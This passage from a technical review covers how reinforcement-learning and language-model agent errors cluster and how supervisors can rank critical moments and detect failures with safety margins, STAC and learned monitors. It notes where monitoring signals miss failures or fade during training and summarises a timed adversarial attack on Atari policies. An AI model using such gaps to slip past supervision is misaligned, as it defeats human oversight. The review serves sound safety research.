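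If drift causes the clustering, the records should show that states become less like those in training after the first error, and that errors continue until the policy returns to familiar states. An evaluator can test this with DAgger, a training method that Ross and colleagues propose. The policy acts, an expert labels the right action in each state it reaches, and the policy trains on all the examples collected so far. If the evaluator adds only states that follow a first error, and the later errors disappear while first errors remain as common as before, drift is the likely cause.

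### Regions that are hard to handle

A policy can also make several errors in a row because it stays in a difficult region of states. A car on an icy bend may need precise steering for three seconds, and a policy that steers badly on ice will make errors throughout the bend even if no error causes the next. Within such a region, the error rate should be about the same after a correct step as after an error, provided the evaluator compares similar states.

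The direct test is to put the policy in the region without a preceding error. An expert can drive to the start of the bend and then hand control to the policy. If the policy errs as often as it does when it drives there itself, the region itself is causing the errors. Handing over control earlier, on the approach, would mix errors in the region with mistakes made on the way in.

Comparing a policy's attention with a human's may also help show what makes a region hard. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, collected 100 frames per game from just before Atari policies lost a life. They blurred small parts of each frame and measured how much the network's output changed, to map the areas that influenced it. They then compared this map with a prediction of where an expert human would look.

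In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploring rooms full of traps, the policy's map resembled the human map less before a lost life than in ordinary play. In one example, the policy's map gave little weight to a nearby enemy. In Ms. Pac-Man and the submarine game Seaquest, the two maps were more alike before a lost life, which suggests that the policy detected the danger but chose the wrong action. In one frame, Ms. Pac-Man ran into a ghost that the policy's map had highlighted.

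The distinction suggests different remedies, but this evidence for it is weak. Guo and colleagues warn that such maps can suggest explanations but not establish them. The frames also come from just before the loss of a life, and the action that caused the loss may have come much earlier.

### States that training rarely reached

Rarely visited states can be hard for a policy because it had little practice in them. These states produce clusters of errors when one leads to another. In Connect Four, discs never leave the grid, so an unusual arrangement tends to stay unusual until the end of the game. A cart-pole controller, by contrast, may leave familiar states for only a few steps before it steadies the pole.

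Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, checked AlphaZero's value estimates in every legal position of tic-tac-toe. The estimates were worst in positions that training had rarely or never visited, and some confidently predicted a loss in a won position. The program still played optimally because its search and separate move predictions made up for the bad estimates. Poor estimates in rare states may therefore cause errors, but they cannot be counted as errors themselves.

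Neumann and Gros ranked Connect Four positions by how often they occurred and compared the networks' value estimates with a solver's. The estimates became less accurate as positions became rarer, although the solver needed far less time for the rare ones. This suggests that the networks did worse on rare positions because they had less practice with them, not because those positions were harder.

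Rare states don't always come late in the game. In checkers and Oware, a seed-capturing board game, many games converge on the same few endings, so some late positions are among the most common. The largest networks evaluated these endings more accurately than smaller networks did, but evaluated important early positions less accurately.

Rarity also can't explain every concentration of errors. The plain Connect Four policy often makes mistakes in the opening position, even though it encounters that position more than any other.

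An evaluator can check whether rarity in training causes the errors by plotting the error rate against how often each kind of state appeared in training. Because rare states may differ in other ways, a stronger test is to train another copy of the policy with extra episodes that start in the suspect states. Grupen and colleagues trained a version of AlphaZero from random legal positions as a benchmark for how accurate its estimates could become when it visited every state many times. If extra training in the suspect states removes the errors, rarity was probably the cause. If the errors remain, the network may be too small or may lack information it needs.

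New objects cause a different problem from familiar objects in new arrangements. Guo and colleagues also tested frames from late game stages that human experts had reached but the policies had not. In Montezuma's Revenge, the policy's map missed an unfamiliar enemy. In Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, the later stages only had more or faster known objects, and the maps stayed close to the human ones. More practice with known enemies may therefore not prepare a policy for a new one.

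### Hidden information

Two situations can give a policy the same input but require different actions. Suppose a robot can't sense whether its gripper holds a cup. It should move towards the table if it has the cup, but not if the cup has slipped out. Once the cup has slipped out, the robot will make the same error at every step until something reveals that the gripper is empty.

Errors can cluster when a policy's observations leave out a fact it needs to choose the right action. A sign of this is that the same action is sometimes right and sometimes wrong for nearly identical observations. To find the missing fact, an evaluator needs a fuller record than the policy receives, such as a simulator's record of where a hidden cup is. The evaluator can then train a second policy that receives this fact and see whether the clusters disappear.

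Memory can sometimes replace a missing sensor. A robot that remembers feeling the cup slip can infer that its gripper is empty. To test whether past observations contain enough information, researchers can compare three versions of the policy: one with neither aid, one with memory and one with a gripper sensor. If only the sensor helps, the policy either had no way to infer that the gripper was empty or failed to learn how.

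### Changed surroundings and faulty sensors

A policy may depend on a pattern that held throughout training but later fails. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so a policy can judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tests this shortcut by editing the game's memory so that the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The ball moves as before, but the policies play worse.

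This experiment also shows why attention maps can mislead. Maps of Pong policies highlight the ball and both paddles, so an observer could conclude that a policy was tracking the ball. Changing the opponent's movement revealed that the policy relied on the opponent's paddle.

The researchers also checked whether their altered games were simply harder. People who had practised the original versions did better on 13 of 15 altered games, slightly worse on one and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. Policies trained with IMPALA, the most robust of the standard methods tested, lost more than half their performance on 10 of the 15.

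An evaluator could use the altered games to test why errors cluster by switching the alteration on at a random moment and off again 200 steps later. If errors rise when the alteration starts and fall when it ends, the policy depends on what changed. If they continue long after the original game returns, the policy has probably also drifted into states it can't handle.

Faulty sensors can produce the same pattern, with errors starting and stopping at times unrelated to the policy's actions. If the evaluator knows the true readings, they can test for this without rerunning the episode by feeding the policy the true reading from each step of the burst and checking what it would have done. If most of the errors disappear, the fault caused them. But the fault may also have pushed the system into an unfamiliar state, where the policy could keep choosing badly even with accurate readings.

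### Correcting one action and handing back control

In the most informative experiment, the evaluator corrects the first error in a cluster, hands control back to the policy and counts the errors that follow. The evaluator uses the branched simulation described earlier to run two groups of continuations from the state just before the error. One group starts with the policy's original mistake, and the other starts with the best available action.

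The evaluator can also run the reverse experiment by forcing an error during a calm stretch. The table shows the results each cause would usually produce.

| Cause | After correcting the first error | After forcing an error in a calm stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Drift into unfamiliar states | Most later errors disappear | A new cluster often follows |
| Hard region | Errors continue while the policy stays there | Few errors follow |
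| Rare states entered without an error | Errors continue until familiar states return | Few errors follow, unless the forced error leads to rare states |
| Hidden information | Errors continue while the missing fact matters | Few errors follow |
| Changed surroundings or faulty sensor | Errors continue until the change or fault ends | Few errors follow |

Suppose the original mistake leads to an average of 6 more errors in the next 50 steps, and the corrected action leads to 1.5. Correcting that one action then removes 75% of the later errors. If the evaluator runs 40 continuations per group and each group's error count has a standard deviation of 4, the 95% interval for the difference of 4.5 is about 2.7 to 6.3. This result applies only to this cluster, so the evaluator has to repeat the test on many others.

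Evaluators should compare corrected runs with new runs that repeat the original mistake, rather than with the errors already on record. They usually pick a cluster because it was unusually bad, so if the task or policy is partly random, new runs from the same state will tend to contain fewer errors even without a correction. Comparing against the recorded errors would therefore make the correction look more effective than it was.

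Lost positions can distort the count in the other direction. After the wrong cart-pole push, no further errors are possible, while the corrected run continues for hundreds of steps with new chances to err. The evaluator should compare error rates only on steps where an error was still possible, and report the number of those steps in each group. Any outside disturbance, such as a sensor freeze, must also happen at the same times in both groups.

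Even a clear result can have two explanations. If turning the wheel correctly prevents later errors, the correction may have kept the policy in familiar states, or it may have kept the car away from a hard region, such as an icy patch. The correction works for a supervisor either way, but the explanation matters for retraining. An evaluator can start the policy in the states that followed the error and check whether extra practice there helps.

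Remman and Lekkas came close to this design in their Mountain Car experiments, but they measured the return, not the number of later errors. On a real robot, an evaluator could instead correct a randomly chosen half of the harmless errors that a supervisor spots, then compare what happens after the corrected and uncorrected errors.

### Evidence from language-model agents

Rahman and colleagues provide step-by-step labels, which studies of games and robots lack. Their language-model agents repaired software or carried out tasks in a computer terminal. In the software tasks, the chance of an error was 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after an error. In the terminal tasks, it was 5.3% after a correct step and 58.1% after an error.

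The researchers also used a language model to label each mistake as a fresh one (a *root error*) or a consequence of an earlier one (a *cascade error*). Root errors made up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run, 46% in the middle third and 39% in the last. This fits the idea that early errors cause later ones, but the labels are a model's interpretation, and the researchers did not test them by correcting the early mistakes and rerunning the tasks. Agreement with a second model's labels was only moderate. Even if the labels are right, fixing the early mistakes would leave many fresh errors near the end.

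After a first mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs, but the rate was 72% for software and 19% for computer use. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because software tests expose mistakes and confirm repairs. Noticing the mistake made little difference by itself. In both kinds of task, the recovery rates of agents that noticed and agents that didn't differed by no more than two percentage points.

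In about 43% of failed runs, the annotators found no single turning point, and Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up gradually. A supervisor who waited for one decisive error in these runs would have had no moment to step in.

The jumps from 3.0% to 40.4% and from 5.3% to 58.1% also pool steps from many runs, so runs with many errors could account for part of them. The published totals allow a rough check. Of the 1,851 computer-use runs, 1,022 contained no errors, and the other 829 contained 6,257. If both groups had the same average length, about 24% of the steps in the runs with errors were errors. If those errors were independent and equally likely in each of the 829 runs, the pooled chance of an error would still be about 24% after an error and 9% after a correct step, a ratio of 2.6. The same calculation for software gives a ratio of 2.3.

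Simply dividing runs into clean and flawed doesn't explain the measured ratios of 10.9 and 13.7, but large differences among the flawed runs could. In an extreme case, 19% of the computer-use steps could belong to runs in which each step independently had a 58% chance of error, and the rest to runs with no errors. This would almost exactly reproduce both computer-use figures, even though no error affected another. The real runs weren't divided that sharply, since 45% of them contained an error, but a less extreme mixture could have the same effect. Shuffling the labels within each run would show how much of the ratio comes from differences between runs.

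The size of the effect may not carry over to games or robots. A language-model agent usually reads a record of its own earlier reasoning and actions, so a false assumption can keep influencing it directly, while a policy without memory has no such record. One step for a language-model agent may also be a complete command or edit, while a robot may choose many actions per second. A wrong edit stays in a file until someone changes it, but a small steering error may correct itself or become impossible to undo within a second. Rahman and colleagues did not test agents that act in the physical world and leave open whether the same patterns hold there.

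## Ranking moments by how much a wrong action would cost

To decide when to look, a supervisor can rank moments by how much reward a wrong action would lose. Researchers can estimate this amount from the policy's own network with little computation. But a moment can rank high even if the policy almost never chooses a wrong action there.

### High stakes and likely errors

The average loss in a state depends on two things:

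$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,L(s,a)=e(s)\times\bar L(s)$$

Here $e(s)$ is the chance of an error, counting any loss above zero as an error, and $\bar L(s)$ is the average loss when an error happens. Suppose a wrong action at a busy junction causes a loss of 100, but a driving policy makes one only once in 10,000 visits, so the average loss per visit is 0.01. In a car park, a wrong action causes a loss of 1 and the policy makes one in every ten visits, so the average loss per visit is 0.1. A supervisor who ranked moments by stakes would watch the junction, although perfect supervision would prevent ten times as much loss per visit in the car park.

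There are still good reasons to rank by stakes. An error rate of one in 10,000 visits is hard to measure and could jump if a sensor failed, while a wrong turn at the junction would still do the same damage. A supervisor may also care more about one crash than about a hundred scrapes.

People find it hard to leave a policy alone when the stakes are high. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) showed people how a Pong policy acted at moments when the choice of action mattered, then asked whether they would take control in six game positions, two of them critical. Some participants had seen the policy act correctly in situations like the two critical ones, so they had no reason to intervene, but almost half chose to take over anyway. The study had only about 12 people per group, and they answered questions about pictures instead of supervising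 a live game.

Whether errors are more common at critical moments seems to depend on the task. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied robot policies that learned by copying demonstrations. It measured how critical each moment was by how much the most harmful small change to the expert's action would raise the chance of failure. In a cube-stacking task, the policy's actions tended to differ more from the expert's at critical moments, and giving those moments more weight in training raised success from 68% to 91%. In a peg-insertion task, the same change made almost no difference (26% and 25%), apparently because the policy was already accurate at the critical moments.

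### Cheap measures of the stakes

One widely used measure comes from research on attacking policies. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wanted to fool a policy by altering a few of the images it received. For a policy that outputs action probabilities, they calculated

$$\max_a\pi(a\mid s)-\min_a\pi(a\mid s)$$

and attacked only when this gap was large. In their Pong example, an attack made the policy miss when the ball was about to reach the paddle, but had no effect on the score when the ball was far away. Across five Atari games, these timed attacks reduced the reward as much as attacking at every step, with about a quarter as many attacks. A supervisor can use the same gap to decide when to watch.

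In another line of research, a teacher with limited time helps a learning program. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* counts the teacher's attention as well as the advice given, because a person may have to watch for a long time to give one useful piece of advice.

Some policies come with estimated action values instead of probabilities. The simplest measure is then the highest value minus the lowest. Huang and colleagues instead subtract the average value from the highest, which better reflects the danger of a random choice. Suppose four actions have values of 10, 10, 10 and 0. The gap between highest and lowest is 10, even though three of the four actions are optimal, while the gap between highest and average is only 2.5. If the values are 10, 0, 0 and 0, the gap to the lowest is still 10, but the gap to the average rises to 7.5.

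Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions:

$$H(s)=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\ln\pi(a\mid s)$$

Huang and colleagues treat low entropy as a sign of high stakes. The entropy is 1.39 when four actions are equally likely, and 0.17 when one has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each. This approach makes sense for their policies because training rewarded random behaviour, so a policy gained by acting randomly wherever the choice made little difference. Other training methods can produce a policy that strongly favours one action in every state, which makes every state look critical. Even with their own policies, Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable.

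In other systems, high entropy marks the critical moments. *CARL* (2025) studied language-model agents that search for information, and resampled their actions to see how much the outcome changed. In more than half of the states, the choice of action had almost no effect on the outcome. In about 10% it had a large effect, and those states had higher entropy. *DiVeR* (2026) takes several possible actions from a robot policy and measures how much they differ inside the network. In its example, they differed more just before a grasp than during free movement. A supervisor who assumed that low entropy meant danger would have watched the wrong moments in both cases, so an evaluator has to check whether high or low entropy marks the critical moments for each policy.

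Action values can also highlight the wrong moments. In a task where a robot picks up a hammer and drives in a nail, Ciftci and colleagues found that the most critical phase was just before the grasp, as the gripper lined up with the handle. A small misalignment there could make the robot drop the hammer later. The gap between the best and average action values and the variance of those values both missed this phase. They peaked during contact, when the estimated values differed most between arbitrary actions. A policy is more likely to be slightly off than to choose an arbitrary action, so these measures partly reflect mistakes it would rarely make.

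### Measuring criticality in a simulator

None of these measures shows how much reward is actually at stake. Grushin and colleagues therefore define *criticality* as the expected loss of reward if random actions replaced the policy's for $n$ steps, starting at step $t$:

$$c(t,n)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R]$$

$R$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onward, and $\pi'(t,n)$ is the same policy except that it acts randomly from step $t$ through step $t+n-1$. For $n=1$, the measure is the value of the policy's action minus the average value over all actions. It matches the best-minus-average gap if the policy picks the best action and the estimated values are correct.

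The researchers estimate criticality with the branched simulation described earlier, playing $n$ random actions in each branch before the policy resumes. The estimate is the average drop in reward compared with an undisturbed run. They stop each run after 459 steps because a discount factor of 0.99 reduces later rewards to less than 1% of their undiscounted value.

The number of repetitions depends on how much the results vary. Grushin and colleagues run at least 10 and continue until the 95% interval extends no more than 0.2 either side of the estimate. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1, this takes about

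$$\left(\frac{1.96\times 1}{0.2}\right)^2\approx 96$$

runs for each moment and each value of $n$, which is far too slow for live supervision.

One alternative to replacing the policy's action with a random one is to use the action it rates worst, but that action may not actually be bad. Another is to use the variance of the reward across actions, but this can rank situations in the wrong order. Suppose the policy picks the best of 21 actions, which earns 100, and the other 20 all earn −100. A random action earns about 190 less than the best one on average, and the variance is 1,814. If the rewards instead run evenly from −100 to 100, the variance rises to 3,667, even though a random action earns only 100 less on average.

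### From a cheap signal to a safety margin

A *safety margin* is the number of random actions an agent can take before the expected loss passes a chosen limit. Grushin and colleagues calibrated an easily computed signal against measured criticality so that a supervisor could look up the margin during play. They used two training algorithms, A3C and APE-X, on the Atari games Pong and Beamrider. For A3C, which learns action probabilities, the signal was the gap between the highest and lowest log probability. A gap of 5 means the most likely action is about 148 times as likely as the least likely one. For APE-X, which learns action values, the signal was the gap between the highest and lowest value.

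For each policy, they took one moment from each of 1,000 episodes. They picked half of these moments at random. They chose the other half to cover the range of signals evenly, because most moments have a low signal. To do this, they repeatedly took the moment whose signal was furthest from those already sampled. They measured criticality at each moment for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions.

They then removed the 5% of moments with the highest signals, which were too sparse to analyse, and smoothed the rest. This gave a range of likely criticalities for each signal value and $n$. The 95th percentile of that range is a cautious upper limit, because about 95% of moments with that signal should have a criticality below it. If the limit fell as the signal rose, they raised it to its previous level so that a stronger signal never produced a larger margin.

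The table shows invented upper limits for three signals.

| Signal | $n=1$ | $n=2$ | $n=4$ | $n=8$ | $n=16$ | $n=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 5.5 |

Suppose the supervisor accepts an expected loss of up to 1.0. With a signal of 3, the limit is 0.9 for four random actions and 1.8 for eight, so the safety margin is 4. The true margin may be 5, 6 or 7, since nobody tested those numbers. With the same tolerance, the margin is 8 for a signal of 1 and 1 for a signal of 6. If the supervisor accepts a loss of only 0.5, the margins for signals of 1, 3 and 6 fall to 4, 2 and 0.

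The tolerance applies to the average loss, so a single outcome can be much worse. A moment with a 5% chance of losing 10 has an expected loss of 0.5 and would pass the stricter test.

Grushin and colleagues checked the limits on 200 moments left out of the calibration. Criticality should exceed the limit in 5% of cases, and it did so in 0% to 7% across both games, both algorithms and all six values of $n$, which is close given the sample size. But these figures average over all signal values. The researchers roughly estimate that the limit at any one value rests on the equivalent of 35 to 51 samples, so a limit meant to hold 95% of the time may hold only about 85% of the time at that value.

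The table also has no entries for the highest signals, because the researchers removed those moments. These signals are the most likely to alert a supervisor, who should assume a margin of zero for any signal above the table's range.

### A strong policy with an unreliable signal

The Pong policies won nearly every point, but their signals were less dependable, so a high score doesn't show that a policy's signal is accurate. With A3C, the signal underestimated criticality over part of its range, and some moments with a medium signal were more critical than moments with a higher one. Raising the limits corrects for this by making the margins smaller, so a supervisor who uses those margins will watch many harmless moments.

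With APE-X, the upper limit was often lower for 32 random actions than for 16. The policy could remain in trouble after the random actions stopped and lose a second point. In some cases, this was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32.

This resembles the experiment described earlier in which an evaluator forces an error during a calm stretch to see whether more errors follow. But Grushin and colleagues counted lost points rather than errors, so the second loss may have come from new mistakes or from a position from which the policy could no longer recover.

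### The Beamrider test

Grushin and colleagues tested the margins on Beamrider policies of intermediate skill. In each of 100 episodes, they read the margin one, two and four steps before the player's ship was destroyed. They compared these readings with the average over all steps.

| Algorithm and tolerance | 1 step before | 2 steps before | 4 steps before | Average over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
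| APE-X, 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| A3C, 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 3.09 |
| APE-X, 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 4.72 |
| A3C, 1.0 | 2.48 | 4.00 | 3.42 | 9.20 |

For A3C, the margins four steps before the loss were already about a third of the average. For APE-X, they were almost the same as the average, so the warning came only in the last two or three steps.

One step before a loss, the signal was in its top 5% 47% of the time for A3C and 22% of the time for APE-X. A signal unrelated to losses would be there 5% of the time, so the signal did much better than chance for both agents. With 100 episodes, the 95% intervals are about 37% to 57% for A3C and 14% to 31% for APE-X.

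APE-X's margin was exactly zero before every loss, but this isn't a perfect warning because margins of zero must be fairly common. The margin never rises as the signal rises, and 78% of the losses had a signal below the top 5%. Since those signals gave a margin of zero, every higher signal did too. Margins of zero therefore covered more than 5% of all steps, though the published figures don't show how much more.

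It isn't clear why A3C did better. The two policies differed in their training and the kind of signal they supplied. The tested version of APE-X also added random noise to its network during play, which slightly changed the action values each time.

### Whether watching 5% of steps would prevent half the losses

Grushin and colleagues estimate that watching 5% of decisions could prevent roughly half the errors, based on A3C's 47%. Their shorter account, *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024), says only that such supervision could improve safety. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because nobody intervened in the test, and the researchers leave a study with human supervisors to future work.

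The share of losses with a useful warning could be higher or lower than 47%. It could be lower because one step of warning is probably too short for a person to act on, and the ship may already have been certain to be hit. It could be higher because the signal may have been high earlier and fallen by the time the researchers read it.

The number of false alarms matters too. In a 2,000-step episode, flagging 5% of steps means flagging 100. At A3C's rate, only about one in 200 flagged steps would be the last step before a loss. Some of the others might also be good times to intervene, but the test doesn't show how many, or whether the flagged steps cluster into a few periods that a person could manage.

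Random actions are also a poor model of a policy's own errors, especially when those errors cluster. A cart-pole policy with a frozen sensor may push left eight times in a row. Eight random pushes would all go left only once in 256 tries, and they would usually partly cancel out. A margin of 8 could therefore be far too generous for a burst of identical errors, or too strict for a policy whose errors are usually close to the best action.

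The most serious problem is that true criticality, as defined, can be lowest when a supervisor could help most. Suppose a policy steers into an enemy ship and has an expected return of 2. Random actions would also return 2, but the best action would return 10. A supervisor could raise the return by 8, yet true criticality is zero because random actions would do no worse than the policy.

Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the easily computed signal can still be high. The network learned its estimates from many similar situations, and it may have learned to act well in most of them. If a wrong action was very harmful in those situations, the network will probably rate its preferred action far above the worst one here too, even when the preferred action is wrong. By this account, the signal helps because it differs from the quantity used to calibrate it, so the 95% limit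 provides no guarantee at these moments. The calibration also left out the last 32 steps of every episode, so it included few moments like those just before a loss.

The A3C result gives this argument some support, but 53% of A3C's losses and 78% of APE-X's came without a signal in the top 5%. The argument works best for slips in familiar situations and is weaker for rare states, where the value estimates of the AlphaZero networks described earlier were often wrong.

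Another definition avoids the problem by comparing the best action with what the policy usually does. *Critical-State RL* (2026), written for language-model agents that use tools, requires a critical state to have

$$\max_a Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}[Q(s,a)]\ge\Delta$$

where $\pi_0$ is a reference policy and $\Delta$ is a positive threshold. If the reference is the policy under supervision, the enemy-ship example gives 8 instead of zero. This is the average loss from the start of this section, so it combines the stakes with the chance of an error. Its drawback is that the evaluator needs to know the value of the best action, which is the hard part of labelling errors in the first place.

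A direct test of the 5% claim would let a stronger policy take over at the flagged steps, then compare the number of losses prevented with the number prevented by the same amount of help at other times. *Learning When to Think* (2026) uses this kind of control in a different experiment, with policies that can spend more computation on some decisions than on others. The researchers limit computation at the decisions that received the most, then at an equal number of randomly chosen decisions, and compare the drops in performance. They point out that the first changed action also changes which states the policy visits later, so the difference includes those later effects.

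### Signals that fade during training

A signal that works at one stage of training may stop working later, even if the policy keeps improving. *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tracked the variance of a network's action values during training. One of the tasks was a maze with a gap 0.3 units high between two cliffs. Each move covered 0.5 units, so any move up or down inside the gap ended in a fall.

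Five networks followed a fixed schedule for reducing random exploration during training. In the run shown from this group, the network learned to distinguish the gap as critical but lost this distinction later in training. Five other networks reduced exploration only when their average reward improved, and the network in the run shown from this group kept the distinction. Both groups earned about the same reward, and each network visited the gap about 6,000 times.

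The same thing happened in simulated highway driving. With the fixed schedule, the variance in four dangerous scenarios rose until about episode 1,000 and then fell, while the reward continued to improve. With the adaptive schedule, the variance fell in only one of the four scenarios, after about episode 1,500.

The reward can stay high because a policy only needs to rank the best action first and doesn't need accurate values for fatal actions it no longer takes. The estimates for those actions may drift because recent falls disappear from the training data as exploration decreases. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues instead emphasise how the networks explored. The networks that kept the distinction had moved left and right more often in the gap, which let them spend longer there. The researchers also caution that high variance may reflect uncertainty in the network's estimates, so some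 of the decline could be the network becoming more certain.

In the maze, the cliffs were just as dangerous at the end of training as at the beginning. A supervisor who relied on the faded signal would have stopped watching the gap, and the reward would not have revealed the problem. Evaluators should therefore repeat the calibration after every retraining and include some situations they already know are dangerous.

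## Detecting a failure while it is developing

A criticality signal shows where a wrong action would have serious consequences, whether or not the policy is about to take one, while a failure detector detects signs that the policy is already starting to fail. Such a detector is more useful when errors cluster, because an alarm during the first few errors gives a supervisor a chance to prevent the rest. Most of the recent detectors are for robots that learned by copying demonstrations, and researchers usually test how well the alarms separate failed episodes from successful ones.

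### Surprise and disagreement

Yahja, Kaviani and colleagues (2023), in *DeepADMR*, monitored a reinforcement-learning policy that passes messages between moving radios. Training had also produced a network that estimates the value $V$ of each state. After every step, they calculated the *temporal-difference error*:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The error is large when a step turns out much better or worse than the network expected. In the earlier cart-pole example, the value might be 400 before the wrong push and 19 after it. With a reward of 1 and no discounting, the error is −380, which is exactly the loss from the push. During the fall, the value drops by 1 per step while a reward of 1 arrives, so the error returns to zero.

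That spike appears only if the value network's prediction didn't already include the effect of the wrong push. If the network accurately predicts the policy's own returns and the policy always pushes the wrong way in that state, the predicted value beforehand is 20, and the error is $1+19-20=0$. Temporal-difference error is therefore suited to detecting changes since training, such as a jammed radio or a broken sensor, but it can miss mistakes that the policy makes routinely. In tests by Yahja and colleagues, the error shifted and stayed shifted when a jammer interfered or when the radio network grew from the 12 radios used in training to 50. The method also needs the reward during operation, so they had to redesign their reward to let each radio calculate it from the acknowledgements it received.

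Another sign of trouble is disagreement among several networks trained separately for the same task. Checking for this requires no examples of failure, but it does require training and running all the networks. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023), two detectors of this type raised many false alarms when a robot was grasping or releasing an object. People demonstrate these movements in different ways, so the networks can disagree even when each of their choices would work. Networks that learned from the same data may also all agree on the same wrong action, which is harder to notice.

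One of those detectors also used a learned estimate of failure risk. The estimate drifted as the robot progressed through the task, so a fixed threshold gave false alarms near the start and missed failures near the end.

### STAC, step by step

Some robot policies predict a sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then predict again, so the end of one prediction covers the same moments as the start of the next. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), a detector that compares the overlapping parts of successive predictions. A robot may plan to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but if it keeps switching between the two, it will probably hit something.

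1. In a typical setting, the policy predicts 16 actions, carries out 4 and predicts again. The last 12 actions of the old prediction and the first 12 of the new one cover the same steps.
2. The policy is partly random, so two single predictions may differ even when nothing is wrong. STAC draws a batch of 32 or more predictions each time and measures the distance between the overlapping parts of the two batches.
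3. It adds up these distances from the start of the episode.
4. It raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers record the final sum of each of 50 successful episodes and take the 95th percentile.

One of the distances they use is the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

$$\hat D=\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]+\mathbb{E}[k(b,b')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)],\qquad k(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\beta}$$

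Here $a$ and $a'$ come from the old batch, $b$ and $b'$ come from the new one, and $\beta$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The function $k$ is 1 for identical sequences and close to 0 for very different ones. If the two batches are alike, the terms cancel. If the sequences within each batch are nearly identical but the two batches are very different from each other, the distance is close to 2.

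The threshold limits false alarms to about 5% of successful episodes, provided that new episodes resemble the 50 used to set it. It does not guarantee that any minimum share of failures will be caught. With only 10 successful episodes, as in the real-robot test, the lowest false-alarm rate that can be guaranteed is 1 in 11, even if the threshold is set at the highest recorded sum.

In one simulated task, two robot arms fold down the lids of a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of episodes with familiar boxes and 41% with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Across both groups, STAC detected 99% of failures and raised no alarm in 94% of successes. Detectors that measured how unfamiliar the scene looked raised an alarm in every successful episode with an unfamiliar box. One of them raised an alarm after an average of only 1.6 seconds in the failed episodes with these boxes, but that speed means little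 given its false alarms. On a real robot pushing a chair under a table, STAC detected 8 of 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successes.

STAC's detection rate also depends on how often the policy makes a new prediction. In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, STAC caught 95% of failures when the policy made a new prediction after every eight actions, but only 61% when it did so after every two. When predictions are only two actions apart, they look alike even in a failing episode because so little has changed. Policies that choose one action at a time, such as the cart-pole and Atari policies described earlier, make no overlapping predictions, so STAC can't monitor them.

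### Policies that are steadily wrong

In tests where the policy failed mostly by sticking to a bad plan, STAC caught 44% of failures. Its worst result was 12%, on a task in which two robot arms had to cover a box with a blanket and the policy often confidently put the blanket in the wrong place.

This is a serious gap for detecting clusters, because a long run of errors with one persistent cause may produce no inconsistency at all. The robot described earlier that carried an empty gripper to the plate made an error at every step, but its movements followed a smooth plan.

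Agia and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model, which takes video and text as input, and asked it whether the robot was making progress. Together, the two detectors caught 93% of the steady failures, while the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. The model they used took 14 seconds on average to reply, so it could help only with slow failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, which continues this work, keeps the same design and notes that a guaranteed detection rate would require failed episodes for calibration, that false alarms can add up when detectors are combined, and that the method detects failures as they happen instead of predicting them.

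STAC's results on newer policies are uneven. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) tested it on robot policies built from large vision-language models. With the same policy, STAC's area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.98 on a task with cups and 0.18 on a task with a drawer. A simpler detector scored 0.97 and 0.83 on the same two tasks. It compares one predicted sequence with the next and divides the difference by the robot's speed, because a given mismatch matters more during slow, precise movements. It is also fast enough to run live, whereas STAC's repeated sampling was too slow with these policies.

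Seligmann and colleagues pair this detector with one that measures how far the policy's internal activations are from those seen in training. The activations can look unusual before the robot's movements become erratic, so the second detector often gives an earlier warning. Neither detector alone was reliable on every task.

### Learning from past failures

If records of failures exist, a classifier can learn what usually precedes them. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) did this for reinforcement-learning policies in cart-pole, Mountain Car and simulated highway driving. It groups states with similar action values, as the team's earlier search for failures did, and keeps a list of the groups visited so far in an episode. A *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, uses this list to estimate the probability that the episode will end in a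 safety violation.

For cart-pole, the training data contained 2,200 episodes, 215 of them unsafe. The monitor could predict violations accurately about halfway through an episode. It also calculates an interval around each probability:

$$\bar X_t\pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_t}{\sqrt m}$$

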